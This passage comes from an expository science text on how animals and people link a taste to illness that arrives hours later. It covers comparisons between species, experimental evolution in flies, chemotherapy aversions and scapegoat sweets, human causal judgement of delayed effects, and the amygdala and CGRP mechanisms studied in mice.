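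*The role of past experience in development of feeding behavior*, a later paper on vampire bats, treats the ability as one the species has lost. It describes them as flexible foragers with some of the largest brains for their size among bats, so a general weakness at learning probably isn't the explanation. But the comparison was not perfectly matched. According to Science News' *Vampire bats don't learn from bad lunch*, the other bats received food flavoured with cinnamon, whereas the vampires drank cow's blood with added citric acid. Only one of the four species has such a narrow diet, so some other peculiarity of vampire bats could be responsible.

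Comparisons between closely related species reduce that problem, but few researchers had tried them. Seligman considered his 1970 article a failure for this reason. He had hoped that others would look for differences in learning between species and ways of life, but although they cited him often, they mostly looked for similarities.

Daly and colleagues made such a comparison with kangaroo rats to test Paul Rozin's suggestion that animals with broad diets need aversion learning more than specialists do. Merriam's kangaroo rat eats some greens and the seeds of many plants. The chisel-toothed kangaroo rat of California's Owens Valley lives almost entirely on the salty leaves of a few desert shrubs. Both can live on grain in the laboratory.

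The experimenters offered each animal a food it had not met before, usually sunflower seeds, and then injected it with lithium chloride or harmless salt water. On later days they offered the food again, at first alone and then beside the animal's usual food. Four experiments gave uneven results:

| Experiment | Animals | Broad diet (Merriam's) | Narrow diet (chisel-toothed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19, wild-caught | Aversion after one illness | None |
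| 2 | 22, wild-caught | None | None |
| 3 | 39, wild-caught | Aversion after one illness | Aversion after two illnesses |
| 4 | 52, born in the laboratory | Aversion after one illness, to sunflower seeds only | None that was statistically significant |

The third experiment is the best evidence for Rozin's idea, but Daly and colleagues listed several reasons for caution. When first given sunflower seeds, the chisel-toothed animals ate about twice as much as the other species did, and when first given wheat, they ate less than a third as much. Each species learned more readily to avoid the food it had been warier of before the illness. The species may also react differently to the injections. Three chisel-toothed animals refused food and died after receiving the supposedly harmless salt water.

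A fifth experiment, which involved no illness, may be more relevant to how animals work out which food is harmful. The experimenters gave 13 animals of each species three new foods at once, barley and two kinds of lentil, and recorded what they ate. In the first hour in which they ate anything new, nine of the Merriam's kangaroo rats tried only one food and none tried all three. Only four of the chisel-toothed animals kept to one food, and five tried all three. If an animal tries one new food at a time and falls ill, it has only one new food to suspect. Merriam's kangaroo rat, the broad-diet species, may therefore solve part of the problem by the way it eats, before any illness.

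Daly and colleagues point out that Rozin's idea also assumes that good aversion learning is a burden to evolve or maintain. Otherwise, specialists should have it too, since even the chisel-toothed kangaroo rat sometimes eats other plants. Seligman argued instead that learning to avoid bad food should be an ancient and widespread ability, because nearly every animal has to choose its food. The vampire bat, a much more extreme specialist than the kangaroo rats, fits Rozin's view better.

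### Evolving a bias in flies

Comparing living species cannot show what caused their differences, because the causes lie in the past. The biologist Aimee Dunlap dismissed earlier explanations of prepared learning as "nothing more than Monday morning quarterbacking", meaning explanations made in hindsight, in an announcement from the University of Missouri–St. Louis. She and David Stephens tried to produce prepared learning in the laboratory instead.

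Dunlap and Stephens (2014), in *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, began with a simple model of when such a bias would help an animal survive and reproduce. The model predicted that natural selection should favour learning from whichever cue has been more reliable over many generations. They tested this on fruit flies, which reproduce quickly, using quinine, a bitter substance that flies avoid. For 40 generations, they paired quinine with colour in some populations and with odour in others.

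Populations with different histories came to learn different associations, some connecting quinine with colour and others with odour, as the model predicted. Stephens and Dunlap had created an environment and let the flies' success in it determine which of them left descendants. In *Evolutionary explanation for why some lessons more easily learned than others* (2014), a release from his university, Stephens distinguishes this method from artificial selection, in which a breeder picks the individuals with a desired trait.

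In an earlier experiment, reported in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, Mery and Kawecki (2002) kept fly populations for 51 generations in conditions they expected to favour learning in general. One of the surfaces where the flies could lay eggs was marked with quinine, and flies that learned to link the two still avoided that surface several hours after the quinine was gone. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of what animals bring to learning before experience, cites the work as evidence that selection can improve how well flies learn about smells. Dunlap and Stephens added that selection can also determine which cue the flies learn from.

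Selection favours a readiness to learn only when some features of the environment change and others stay the same. If the same colour were bitter in every generation, flies that avoided it without any experience would do best. Flies that learn do better when the bitter colour differs from one generation to the next but colour remains a good guide within each fly's life. The same reasoning applies to a rat's food. Poisonous plants and baits vary from place to place, so an inborn list of them would soon be out of date, but wherever a rat lives, poisons usually enter through the mouth.

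The fly experiment shows that a cue's reliability over generations can bias learning, but not that this happened in the ancestors of rats. The flies' unpleasant outcome was a bitter taste rather than illness, so the work has little bearing on how rats came to link a taste with illness hours later. The release's claim that reliability determines what animals can and cannot learn goes beyond what an experiment with two cues and one unpleasant outcome can establish.

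### One kind of learning or several

Revusky held that learning is a single general process whose numerical settings vary by situation. On this view, taste aversion is ordinary conditioning with a very high learning rate and an unusually long tolerance for delay. Several findings support this: rival tastes weaken an aversion, earlier safe experience with a taste slows the learning of an aversion to it, and the aversion fades when the taste keeps returning without illness, as happens with tones and shocks. Long-delay learning also develops alongside working memory in young rats, which suggests that it shares mechanisms with other kinds of learning.

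The settings have to be more complicated than in the standard equations, however. The Rescorla–Wagner model multiplies one learning rate for the cue by another for the outcome, so it ranks the cues in the same order for every outcome. Garcia and Koelling's crossed result rules this out. The general process needs a separate setting for each pairing of a kind of cue with a kind of outcome, with a high setting for taste and illness and a low one for taste and shock. Rat pups have at least some of these settings within a day of birth.

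A general process with inborn settings of this sort already contains an innate prior as defined above. Revusky's reply therefore counts against Seligman's stronger proposal, that prepared associations may obey different laws, but not against the claim that rats are born with a bias. Supporting the stronger proposal would require a law that holds for other learning but fails for taste aversion whatever the settings. The long delays looked like such a case in 1966. Revusky tried to explain them by interference, and Kalat and Rozin by learned safety, using principles that could apply to other learning as well.

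## People who blame an innocent food

One evening in 1966, Martin Seligman ate filet mignon with sauce béarnaise, a tarragon-flavoured sauce that was one of his favourite foods. About six hours later he began to vomit, and he retched for several hours. After that, the sauce tasted foul to him. He learned that stomach flu was going around and concluded that the sauce had not made him ill, but in 1980 he wrote that the dislike had lasted 13 years.

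He turned against nothing else from that meal, including the steak and the white plates. His bias towards blaming a taste would have protected him if the sauce had been bad. But an infection probably made him ill, so blaming any of the food was probably a mistake.

In the earlier invented example of the new sauce and the familiar bread, the sauce took 75 per cent of the blame, with a product of 6 out of a total of 8. Flu was not on the list. Because the probabilities must add up to one, the listed candidates share all the blame when the prior leaves out the true cause. Listing flu with a weight of zero would change nothing, because its product would also be zero. If the animal gave flu a weight of 64 and a likelihood of 0.5, flu would add 32 to the total, and the sauce's share would fall to 6/40, or 15 per cent. Seligman's opinion about the cause changed in roughly this way when he heard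 about the flu, but his reaction to the taste did not.

### How common these aversions are

Many people have a similar story. The psychologist Ilene Bernstein describes three surveys in her 1994 review, *Development of food aversions during illness*. In the earliest, by Garb and Stunkard (1974), 38 per cent of people aged from six to over 60 reported at least one food aversion, typically to the taste of something they associated with a stomach upset. Two later surveys of college-age people found rates of 65 and 57 per cent. Bernstein suggests that the students' first experiences of drunkenness may explain the higher rates.

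These figures include correct aversions as well as mistaken ones. Some of the foods must really have been bad, and a student who can no longer face whisky after a night of drinking it has blamed the right thing. Galef's *Food Aversion and Preference Learning in Humans* describes the usual case as nausea within a few hours of eating a relatively unfamiliar food.

Seligman's six hours fits that description, but his sauce does not, because he had eaten it often. Bernstein also considers novelty perhaps the most important factor in making a food vulnerable to aversions. In the survey of students she ran with Midkiff, aversions formed to sources of protein more often than chance would predict. Rats that could choose between separate sources of protein and carbohydrate while receiving a toxic drug also developed an aversion to the protein. Later work from her laboratory indicated that the protein's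 flavour was responsible, not its effects after digestion, and she came to suspect that a strong smell makes a food more prone to aversions. That might help explain why Seligman blamed a sauce flavoured with tarragon, though his recollection alone can't confirm it.

### Ice cream before chemotherapy

People who report a food aversion in a survey can only guess what made them ill. Chemotherapy drugs often make cancer patients feel sick, so a researcher who gives patients a harmless food before treatment knows that the food didn't cause the sickness.

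In 1978, Bernstein studied taste aversions in children whose chemotherapy drugs caused nausea or vomiting. *Ilene Bernstein and conditioned taste aversions in humans* (Roitman, 2022) calls it the first study to establish a taste aversion in people by controlling both the taste and the illness. Bernstein randomly assigned children to eat Mapletoff, an unusual maple and black walnut ice cream, or play with a toy before treatment. Other comparison groups ate Mapletoff before a type of chemotherapy that did not upset the stomach.

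Some weeks later, Bernstein offered the children a choice between Mapletoff and time with a toy. Those who had eaten Mapletoff before the nauseating drugs tended to choose the toy. The children who had only played with a toy before their treatment ate the ice cream happily, and so did those whose drugs had not made them sick. Neither the nauseating drugs nor the ice cream alone had put children off Mapletoff, so the aversion must have come from the combination.

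In a follow-up, the children could choose between Mapletoff and another unusual ice cream, Hawaiian Delight. Months after the single pairing, those who had eaten Mapletoff before becoming ill ate less of it than the others did, but as much ice cream in total. Bernstein and Webster reported similar results with adult patients in 1980.

Patients also turn against their ordinary food. Degeorge (2023), in *The prevalence of conditioned taste aversions in cancer patients receiving chemotherapy*, interviewed 100 patients, and 42 reported taste aversions to a total of 103 foods. About half of the aversions had spread to other foods with similar sensory properties, and the most likely targets were meat, fish, poultry and other sources of protein. Unlike Bernstein's experiment, the study had no comparison groups, so some patients may have lost their taste for a food for another reason.

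When an illness lasts, this mistake can lead an animal to reject much of its diet. Bernstein and Sigmundi implanted tumours in rats and gave them a new food for ten days. By the end, the rats with tumours were eating less than healthy rats and strongly disliked the food. When the experimenters offered an alternative, the sick rats ate nearly twice as much. They had blamed the food for an illness caused by the tumour, and part of their apparent loss of appetite was dislike of the only food on offer. In a later experiment, rats with tumours ate more when their food changed every three days than when it stayed the same. When Bernstein wrote, it was an open question whether the same process contributes much to weight loss in human patients, who can usually choose something else to eat.

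### Giving the illness a scapegoat

Bernstein's patients blamed a food that had not caused their nausea. Researchers have since tried to use interference between tastes to control which food patients blame. In 1987 Broberg and Bernstein gave patients a distinctive sweet before treatment as a "scapegoat", and it drew the aversion away from ordinary food.

The sweet redirects credit without making it more accurate. The drug still causes the nausea, but the patient now blames a sweet they can do without instead of the meat or eggs of a normal diet. The animal experiments also suggest how to pick a good scapegoat, since animals blame a rival taste most when it is new and comes shortly before the illness.

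In *Prevention of food aversions in cancer patients during treatment*, Mattes (1994) tested scapegoats with 209 patients having chemotherapy, radiotherapy or both. The scapegoats were a fruit drink, halva (a dense sweet) and an odour, which patients encountered before their first treatments. Patients who developed an aversion to the scapegoat formed 30 per cent fewer aversions to their normal foods than patients who developed no such aversion or had no scapegoat. The fruit drink was the most effective scapegoat.

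Mattes grouped the patients partly by how they reacted to the scapegoat, so the groups were not fully random. People who readily form one aversion might be expected to form others, but that would have made the benefit look smaller. The average benefit to everyone offered a scapegoat was presumably less than 30 per cent, because some of them never came to dislike it.

Some patients also begin to feel sick before an infusion starts, in response to the hospital itself. According to an entry in ISRCTN, a registry of clinical trials, this happens in 30 to 59 per cent of cases despite medication. The entry describes a trial in which children newly diagnosed with cancer eat a sweet before every infusion for three cycles of treatment. The researchers hope that the children will link their nausea with the sweet's unusual taste instead of the hospital surroundings.

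### When people judge a delayed cause deliberately

People can also be asked what caused an event, and such experiments at first suggested that they are worse than rats at linking a cause to a delayed effect. In 1989 David Shanks and colleagues asked people how strongly pressing a key caused a triangle to light up on a computer screen. The key worked 75 per cent of the time, but when the light came more than two seconds after the press, people rated the key no higher than one that did nothing.

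Shanks and colleagues conceded that their participants probably expected a computer to respond at once. *Knowledge mediates the timeframe of covariation assessment in human causal induction* (Buehner and May, 2002) pursued this possibility. *Delay and Knowledge Mediation in Human Causal Reasoning* (Buehner, 2002), the doctoral thesis behind the article, describes the experiment. Fifty people pressed a key that lit the triangle 75 per cent of the time, either immediately or after four seconds. The experimenter told only one of the two groups beforehand that the light would sometimes come late, and let that group see it happen.

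According to the thesis, the warning reduced the harm that delays did to learning. A later article, *Causal Induction from Continuous Event Streams* (Buehner and May, 2009), makes the stronger claim that gaps of up to four seconds no longer harmed learning once people knew a delay was possible.

Buehner also tested whether a story could do the work of a warning. Some participants clicked a switch to turn on a light bulb, which people expect to work at once. Others clicked a button to fire a grenade at a distant training range, which people expect to take some seconds. The click worked 75 per cent of the time in both stories. Afterwards the participants judged its effect on a scale from 0 to 100:

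| Experiment | Story | No delay | 5-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 people, each given both stories and every delay | Light bulb | 80 | 50 |
| | Grenade | 82 | 52 |
| 124 people, each given one story and one delay | Light bulb | 56 | 18 |
| | Grenade | 73 | 48 |
| 160 people, each given one story and one delay, with a clearer question | Light bulb | 74 | 39 |
| | Grenade | 75 | 51 |

In the first experiment the story made no difference, perhaps because the participants noticed that the same program ran both versions. In the last, the delay led to a drop of 35 points with the light bulb and 24 with the grenade, a difference just short of statistical significance. Knowing why an effect should be late therefore seems to reduce the drop without eliminating it.

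Knowledge can also lead people to reject a quick cause. Buehner and McGregor (2009), in *Contingency and Contiguity Trade-Offs in Causal Induction*, describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which the apparatus looked as if it would work slowly. People consistently judged the causal link to be strong when the delay was long, and sometimes judged that there was no link at all when it was short. Under the rule of contiguity, the short delays should have received the higher ratings.

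### The same passengers, the opposite culprit

These delays lasted seconds. Hagmayer and Waldmann (2002), in *How Temporal Assumptions Influence Causal Judgments*, used written records to study delays of days and a question much like Seligman's. Thirty students played a doctor on a cruise ship where many passengers had nausea. They all received the same list, which recorded whether each passenger had eaten fish or oysters, whether that was one or two days earlier, and whether the passenger was ill. They then rated each food from −10 (strongly reduces nausea) to +10 (strongly causes it).

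| What the students were told about timing | Rating of fish | Rating of oysters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Fish takes two days to cause nausea, oysters one | +2.6 | −2.2 |
| Oysters take two days to cause nausea, fish one | −2.1 | +1.7 |

Without the timing, the list does not link either food to illness. Half of the passengers who had eaten fish were ill (31 of 62), and so were half of those who had not (18 of 36). A student who believes that fish takes two days to cause illness looks only at fish eaten two days earlier. Of the 28 passengers who had eaten it then, 20 were ill, compared with 29 of the other 70, so fish looks like the cause. For oysters, the same student looks at the day before. Of the 34 passengers who had eaten them then, 11 were ill, compared with 38 of the other 64, so oysters look almost protective. Swapping the two delays reverses the conclusion. The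 reversal was statistically significant, although there were only ten students in each group.

In another experiment Hagmayer and Waldmann said nothing about delays, so the students had to infer them from a hint about how the cause worked. Thirty-two students studied 20 years of records from two towns with mosquito plagues. One town had sprayed an insecticide, and the other had planted a flower that mosquito-eating beetles need for breeding. The records were statistically identical. In both towns, the measure seemed slightly harmful when compared with plagues in the same year, but helpful when compared with plagues in the following year. The students rated the flowers as slightly more effective than the insecticide, 5.4 against 4.2 out of 10, presumably because they expected the flowers to take time to grow and the beetles to take time to breed.

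### What knowledge can revise

A sentence about incubation led the students to revise their prior about timing. In the terms of Bayes' rule, it changed the likelihood they gave to each food causing nausea after a given delay, and they shifted the blame accordingly. Knowing about the flu should have shifted Seligman's blame even more, since the flu was a better explanation. Bernstein writes that food aversions "seem to defy cognition", because people develop them even when they are clearly aware that the food did not make them ill. She adds that rats can learn an aversion even if they are completely anaesthetised when they receive the toxic drug and afterwards, which suggests that the learning does not depend on thinking about the cause.

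The two situations differ in timing as well as in the kind of learning. Seligman heard about the flu after he had been ill, whereas the students knew the incubation times before they saw any evidence. Perhaps his information came too late. Chemotherapy is a better test, because adult patients generally know in advance that the drugs will make them sick, and they form aversions anyway. The ice cream experiments therefore show that knowing the cause doesn't prevent an aversion. But they didn't compare patients who were told the cause with patients who weren't, so they don't show whether knowing it makes the aversion weaker.

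Deliberate judgement can be inflexible too. In a 1999 study by Anne Schlottmann, children aged five to seven learned that a toy contained a slow mechanism, but still preferred the event immediately before the effect as its cause. Adults also rely on closeness in time when they don't know what delay to expect. Buehner and McGregor showed people several flying saucers signalling to a gate. One saucer opened the gate more reliably than the others, but more slowly. People picked the most reliable saucer as long as its delay was no more than about two and a half seconds. At longer delays, they rated it no higher than a less reliable but faster one.

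Knowing that a food was not to blame does not seem to change the dislike that follows nausea. In 1982 Pelchat and Rozin surveyed people who avoided foods to which they were allergic. Those whose allergy caused nausea disliked the taste of the food, while those who got hives or mouth sores liked it as much as ever and wished they could eat it. Galef gives the example of shrimp, which may come to smell unpleasant to someone it has nauseated, while someone who has had trouble breathing after eating it may still want it. A person who avoids shrimp only out of fear could presumably enjoy it again after learning that something else had caused the reaction.

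A false belief can also put people off a food without any illness. *Do you remember that time strawberry ice cream made you sick?* (Jarrett, 2005) reports that psychologists at the University of Washington misled students into believing that strawberry ice cream had made them ill as children, and that the students became less willing to eat it. Information can therefore make people reluctant to eat a food, even though it did not remove Seligman's distaste.

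Rats lose a taste aversion when they keep tasting the food without falling ill. The same experience may work for people even when being told that the food was harmless does not. But a person who finds a food disgusting has little reason to keep eating it, so they may never have the harmless meals that would correct the mistake.

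## How the brain links a past taste to present illness

A rat must keep some record of a drink until the illness begins, but it need not consciously recall the drink, since anaesthetised rats also learn. A brain could link that record to a later outcome in at least three ways, each implying something different about what neurons do during the delay.

### Three ways to cross the gap

Neurons that respond to a taste could keep firing until the illness, or the taste could leave a chemical change in them that lasts until then. The illness would then strengthen the response of neurons that were still firing or changed. Researchers in reinforcement learning call this lingering activity or change an eligibility trace, because it makes an earlier event eligible for credit.

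An animal can learn from a single illness if the trace left by the taste lasts until the illness. A trace that loses half its strength every 30 seconds would halve 60 times in 30 minutes, leaving almost nothing. To keep a tenth of its strength for six hours, it would have to halve only about every 1.8 hours. If every event left such a long-lasting trace, the animal could also blame the afternoon's noises and lights, so something else would have to favour the taste.

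Temporal-difference learning, a method from reinforcement learning, needs no long trace. The learner divides time into steps and predicts, in each situation, what outcome will follow. After each step, it moves the earlier prediction towards the later one:

ΔV(s) = α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the outcome the learner predicts in situation s, s′ is the next situation, and r is any outcome that arrives between the two. α is the learning rate, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later outcomes. The term in brackets is a prediction error, as in the Rescorla–Wagner model, but here a change in the prediction also counts as an error.

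Predictions move back only one step per repetition. Suppose a rat falls ill 30 minutes after it starts to drink, and the half hour consists of six five-minute steps, with the drink in the first. Let α be 0.5, γ be 1 and the illness count as −1. The first illness changes only the prediction for the last five minutes, from 0 to −0.5. The second illness lowers the prediction for the step before that to −0.25. The drink gets a negative value only at the sixth illness, and that value is −1/64, about −0.016. The rat would also have to pass through the same situations each time. Learning without a trace therefore can't explain an aversion that forms after one illness.

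In retrieval, the illness revives the memory of an earlier event, so the two coincide in the brain even though they happened hours apart. The learner then credits only the events whose memories the illness revives. Kwok and Boakes used this idea when they proposed that nausea revives memories of food.

| Account | Taste neurons during the wait | What the illness does | Learning from one illness hours later |
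|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting trace | Keep firing, or keep a chemical change | Strengthens the neurons with a trace | Possible if the trace lasts for hours |
| Temporal-difference learning | No particular activity | Changes the prediction for the last step | Not possible without a trace |
| Retrieval | Can fall silent | Makes them fire again | Possible if a stored record lasts for hours |

The accounts can be combined. A chemical trace, for example, could determine which neurons the illness makes fire again.

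### Mapping the brain at three stages

Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), in *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, looked for the link in mice. Thirsty mice drank 1.2 millilitres of grape Kool-Aid sweetened with saccharin. The flavour was new to half of them, and the other half had drunk it on each of the four previous days. Thirty minutes later, they injected each mouse with either lithium chloride or harmless salt water, which made four groups of eight mice.

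Two days later, the mice could choose between Kool-Aid and water. Mice that had tasted the flavour for the first time before the lithium strongly avoided it that day and on the next two. Mice that already knew the flavour continued to prefer it to water despite the lithium. The combined effect of novelty and lithium had a p-value of about 0.000002, while lithium alone had no detectable effect.

Because novelty decided whether the mice learned, the experimenters looked for brain regions that responded differently to the same drink when it was new than when it was familiar. They scanned each whole brain with a microscope and used software to count the cells that contained FOS, a protein that neurons make after they have been active. The average was about 259,000 cells per animal. They killed some mice an hour after the drink, some an hour after the lithium, and some an hour after a second drink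 of the flavour two days later. At each stage they compared 12 mice for which the flavour had been new with 12 for which it had been familiar.

Of the 200 brain regions tested, 130 responded differently depending on whether the flavour was new or on the stage of the experiment. During drinking, about as many regions responded more to the new flavour as to the familiar one. Those that responded more to the new flavour included the insular cortex, which receives taste signals, and the amygdala, a group of structures deep in the brain that take part in associative learning. Other regions, most strongly the lateral septum, responded more to the familiar flavour. After the lithium, responses across the brain shifted towards the new flavour, and they had not shifted back two days later. A network of 12 amygdala regions was the only group that responded more to the new flavour at all three stages,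 with the clearest difference in the central amygdala.

To test whether the lateral septum could affect learning, the experimenters used a drug to excite it in 18 mice while the mice drank a new flavour, and compared them with 12 controls. The treated mice did not learn the aversion normally, and in a separate set of mice the same treatment reduced the central amygdala's response to the illness. Activity typical of a familiar flavour may therefore keep mice from linking a new flavour to illness.

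FOS counts show that the same region was active during drinking and during illness. Because each animal is measured only once, they don't show whether the same neurons were active both times.

### The flavour pattern returns with the illness

Signals of illness reach the amygdala partly through CGRP neurons, hindbrain cells named after a small protein they produce, calcitonin gene-related peptide. Lithium activates these cells, which connect directly to the central amygdala. Zimmerman and colleagues genetically altered these neurons in mice to respond to light. Thirty minutes after the mice drank, the researchers stimulated the cells intermittently for 45 minutes through an optical fibre, without giving any lithium. The mice developed an aversion to a new flavour but not to a familiar one (six mice per group).

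Stimulating only the fibres that run from these cells to the central amygdala also produced a strong aversion to a new flavour. Inhibiting the same fibres during real sickness caused by lithium weakened the aversion but did not eliminate it. CGRP neurons also connect with other regions, and earlier work had shown that at least one of those connections contributes to the learning.

To follow individual neurons, the experimenters implanted probes in the central amygdala. Eight mice drank from two ports, one with the new flavour and one with water. The mice then moved to a different chamber, so that the place where they had drunk could not trigger the flavour's pattern of activity again. After the mice had been there for 30 minutes, the experimenters began stimulating the CGRP neurons.

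Of the 1,104 neurons recorded while the mice drank, 34 per cent responded more to the new flavour and 11 per cent more to water. In a separate experiment, 17 per cent responded more to a flavour that had become familiar. Almost all the neurons became less active when drinking ended, which is evidence against the brain holding a memory of the flavour through continuous firing. When the experimenters stimulated the CGRP neurons with three-second bursts of light, the flavour-preferring neurons fired again in time with each burst. The water-preferring neurons and those with no preference responded much less.

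The selective reactivation of the flavour neurons is what we would expect if illness retrieves the memory of the flavour. It is therefore unlikely that illness activates a separate set of neurons, which join the flavour's pattern later as the memory settles.

The experimenters also trained a computer program to classify the combined activity of the recorded neurons by whether a mouse was drinking the flavour, drinking water or doing neither. It misclassified 4 of 720 test cases. They then used it on the later stages in the six mice with enough neurons. During bursts of stimulation, the program often classified the activity as drinking the flavour and rarely as drinking water.

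Lithium had the same effect in four mice with intact CGRP neurons. In four others whose CGRP neurons had been destroyed beforehand, lithium did not favour the flavour neurons. In a behavioural test, six mice without CGRP neurons accepted the flavour more readily after lithium than seven controls did.

The probes stayed in place overnight, so the experimenters could record from the same neurons when the mice drank the flavour the next day. The flavour neurons that had responded most to the CGRP stimulation responded more strongly to the flavour, while the others changed little. In the mice without CGRP neurons, the response to the flavour fell after the lithium.

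Seven mice drank a cherry flavour on three successive days without falling ill. By the third day, fewer neurons preferred the flavour, and the activity pattern it produced had become more like the pattern for water. This resembles learned safety, but a change across days doesn't show that the pattern weakens in the hours after a single drink.

### What the experiments caused and what they only measured

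The results support different kinds of conclusion:

| Result | Mice | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Exciting the lateral septum during drinking disrupts learning | 18, with 12 controls | Activity there can prevent an aversion |
| Stimulating CGRP neurons 30 minutes after a new drink produces an aversion | 6 per group | This signal is enough to replace lithium |
| Destroying CGRP neurons impairs learning | 6, with 7 controls | Normal learning needs these cells |
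| Destroying CGRP neurons stops lithium from favouring the flavour neurons | 4, with 4 controls | These cells cause the flavour pattern to return |
| Amygdala regions respond more to a new flavour at all three stages | 12 per flavour at each stage | A correlation with learning |
| Flavour neurons that CGRP stimulation excites most respond more the next day | 8 | A correlation with the later memory |

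CGRP neurons therefore cause both the aversion and the return of the flavour pattern. It is less certain that the return causes the aversion, because none of these experiments stopped the flavour neurons from firing again without changing the rest of the illness. Destroying the CGRP neurons removed the return of the pattern along with everything else those cells do. A more direct test would silence only the flavour neurons during the illness and see whether the mice still learned to avoid the flavour.

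In the abstract of their preprint, Zimmerman and colleagues presented the return of the pattern as a mechanism that solves the credit assignment problem, but in the published abstract they wrote only that it "may support" learning. The experimenters knew which group each mouse belonged to, although they automated the experiments and analysis where possible.

### What holds the flavour during the wait

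If the flavour neurons are mostly quiet for half an hour, something other than firing must preserve the link to the drink. Earlier studies had connected taste aversions with two proteins in the amygdala, protein kinase A (PKA) and CREB. PKA is an enzyme that activates CREB, which affects how readily a neuron fires. Researchers think neurons with high CREB activity during conditioning are more likely to become part of the memory.

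Zimmerman and colleagues measured PKA activity in the central amygdala while mice drank. The activity rose sharply when the flavour was new but hardly at all once it was familiar. They suggest that PKA leaves the flavour neurons more responsive to a later illness signal. This mechanism would combine a chemical trace with retrieval, and could explain why a mouse blames a new flavour rather than a familiar one.

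The rise in PKA lasted only tens of seconds, however. The researchers presume that its effects on CREB and on the neurons' excitability last much longer, but they did not track those effects through the 30-minute wait. They also did not block PKA to see whether the flavour pattern still returned. The trace is therefore plausible but unconfirmed, and its duration is unknown.

Most earlier recordings of neurons during aversion learning came from the insular cortex. They consistently showed that an aversion amplifies the cortex's response to the taste and makes it more like the response to naturally unpleasant tastes. Later work found that changes in the connections between neurons there, over hours or days, help turn a general wariness of tastes into an aversion to one taste. Because these changes follow the illness, they better explain how the memory becomes precise than how the brain keeps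 a memory of the taste until the illness begins. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that the amygdala forms an initial memory, which the insular cortex and its connections with the amygdala then refine.

CGRP neurons may also help store the flavour in the first place. In *Ingestion-activated CGRP neurons control learning but not satiety*, Jarvie, Ravi and colleagues found that lithium and another drug that causes nausea strongly activated 30 to 45 per cent of these cells. A separate group of CGRP cells became active when mice drank something they liked. Silencing CGRP neurons only while the mice drank prevented the aversion, although the mice drank as much as usual on the first day of training.

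The experiment complicates the view that one pathway carries the taste and CGRP neurons carry only the illness signal. The mice in Zimmerman's experiments whose CGRP neurons had been destroyed lacked those cells during drinking as well as during the illness, so part of their impairment could have come from a poorer record of the flavour. Jarvie and colleagues don't know how the neurons' activity during drinking contributes.

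### Dopamine in learning about nutrients and toxins

Many accounts of learning treat dopamine, a chemical that certain neurons release, as the brain's general teaching signal. Rewarding stimuli evoke brief bursts of it (Loh and Hurh, 2025). On the usual interpretation, midbrain neurons release more dopamine than normal when an outcome is better than expected and less when it is worse, matching the prediction error in temporal-difference learning.

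Some evidence extends this idea to unpleasant outcomes. *Multi-timescale learning signals in Drosophila dopaminergic neurons* (Choi, Srinivasan and Grover, 2026) reports recordings from one group of dopamine neurons in fruit flies learning to link a cue with something unpleasant. Over successive trials, the neurons' activity moved from the outcome to the cue, and it dropped when the expected outcome did not come. This is the pattern we would expect if a prediction moved back in time, but the shift took repeated trials, whereas a mouse can learn a taste aversion from one.

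Grove, Hakimi and colleagues used light to silence dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a part of the midbrain, in mice during two kinds of learning. Their preprint from Zachary Knight's laboratory in San Francisco, *A lateralized pathway for associating nutrients with flavors*, reports that the mice could still learn which flavours made them ill, which suggests that dopamine is not necessary for all learning of this kind.

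In the test of nutrient learning, each lick of one flavoured drink triggered an infusion of glucose into the mouse's stomach, and each lick of another triggered an infusion of water. After six days of training, the control mice's preference for the flavour paired with glucose had risen from 35 to 81 per cent. In the mice with silenced neurons it went from 48 to 53 per cent, which was no real change. Silencing did not make the mice eat less of foods whose calories they already knew, so a loss of appetite doesn't explain their failure to learn.

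In the toxin test, mice drank a new flavour and received lithium ten minutes after their first lick. Silencing the same neurons did not affect the aversion. The silencing did prevent learning about nutrients, so a technical fault is unlikely to explain the unchanged aversion.

The test for toxins did not involve a long delay, since the mice could keep drinking after the injection. It shows that the aversion can form without normal activity in these dopamine neurons, but they may still be needed when the illness comes hours later. The test also did not silence every dopamine neuron in the brain. In another experiment, Grove and colleagues stimulated the dopamine fibres that end in the dorsolateral striatum, a region involved in movement and habit, after mice licked a flavoured drink. The mice's preference for that flavour fell from 61 to 37 per cent. Dopamine from some neurons may therefore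 be able to teach avoidance, even if lithium can cause it without the neurons in the ventral tegmental area.

The evidence for dopamine's part in learning about nutrients is more specific. Nutrients in the stomach triggered a large release of dopamine in the front of the basolateral amygdala, mainly on the left side of the brain. Stimulating the dopamine fibres there 20 seconds after a mouse licked a calorie-free drink made the mouse prefer the drink's flavour. Silencing the dopamine-responsive neurons there prevented learning about nutrients but left the lithium aversion intact. Lithium did trigger dopamine release further back in the basolateral amygdala, so dopamine can accompany an illness without being necessary for learning from it.

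These results count against a strong version of the dopamine theory, in which the brain learns about every kind of outcome from a single dopamine signal from the ventral tegmental area. The brain could still learn from prediction errors, because CGRP neurons or the amygdala could compute an error for illness without this dopamine. Separate signals for separate outcomes would also help explain selective association. If the signal for illness reaches neurons that respond to flavours and the signal for pain mostly reaches others, a taste can be easy to link with illness and hard to link with pain. Neither laboratory tested shock, so this explanation remains an inference.

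The two kinds of learning also differed in how much delay they allowed. In a pilot experiment, Grove and colleagues gave mice a flavoured drink for ten minutes and infused glucose only after the licking had stopped. The mice did not learn to prefer the flavour. Garcia's vitamin-deficient rats did learn about a benefit that came 30 minutes after a drink, so the failure may be specific to glucose or to this procedure.

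### How the illness finds the right flavour

Zimmerman and colleagues do not show how specific the brain's response to illness is to the flavour that came before it. Their mice drank only one new flavour and plain water, which was familiar. The program that classified the neural activity could therefore label it only as the flavour, water or neither. If illness activated neurons that respond to any new or sweet drink, the program would still have labelled their activity as the flavour.

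The illness signal also excites some amygdala neurons without a recent meal. In a separate recording from four mice, with no flavoured drink, stimulating CGRP neurons excited about 30 per cent of 3,524 amygdala neurons. Perhaps the neurons that respond best to new flavours have the strongest connections from CGRP neurons, whatever the mouse has just drunk. The FOS counts suggest that the drink does matter, because the same stimulation activated more neurons in the central amygdala after a new flavour than after a familiar one. The activated neurons were mostly of the same two cell types in both cases, so cell type does not explain the difference. But these counts compare only new with familiar flavours, so they can't show whether the brain distinguishes one new flavour from another.

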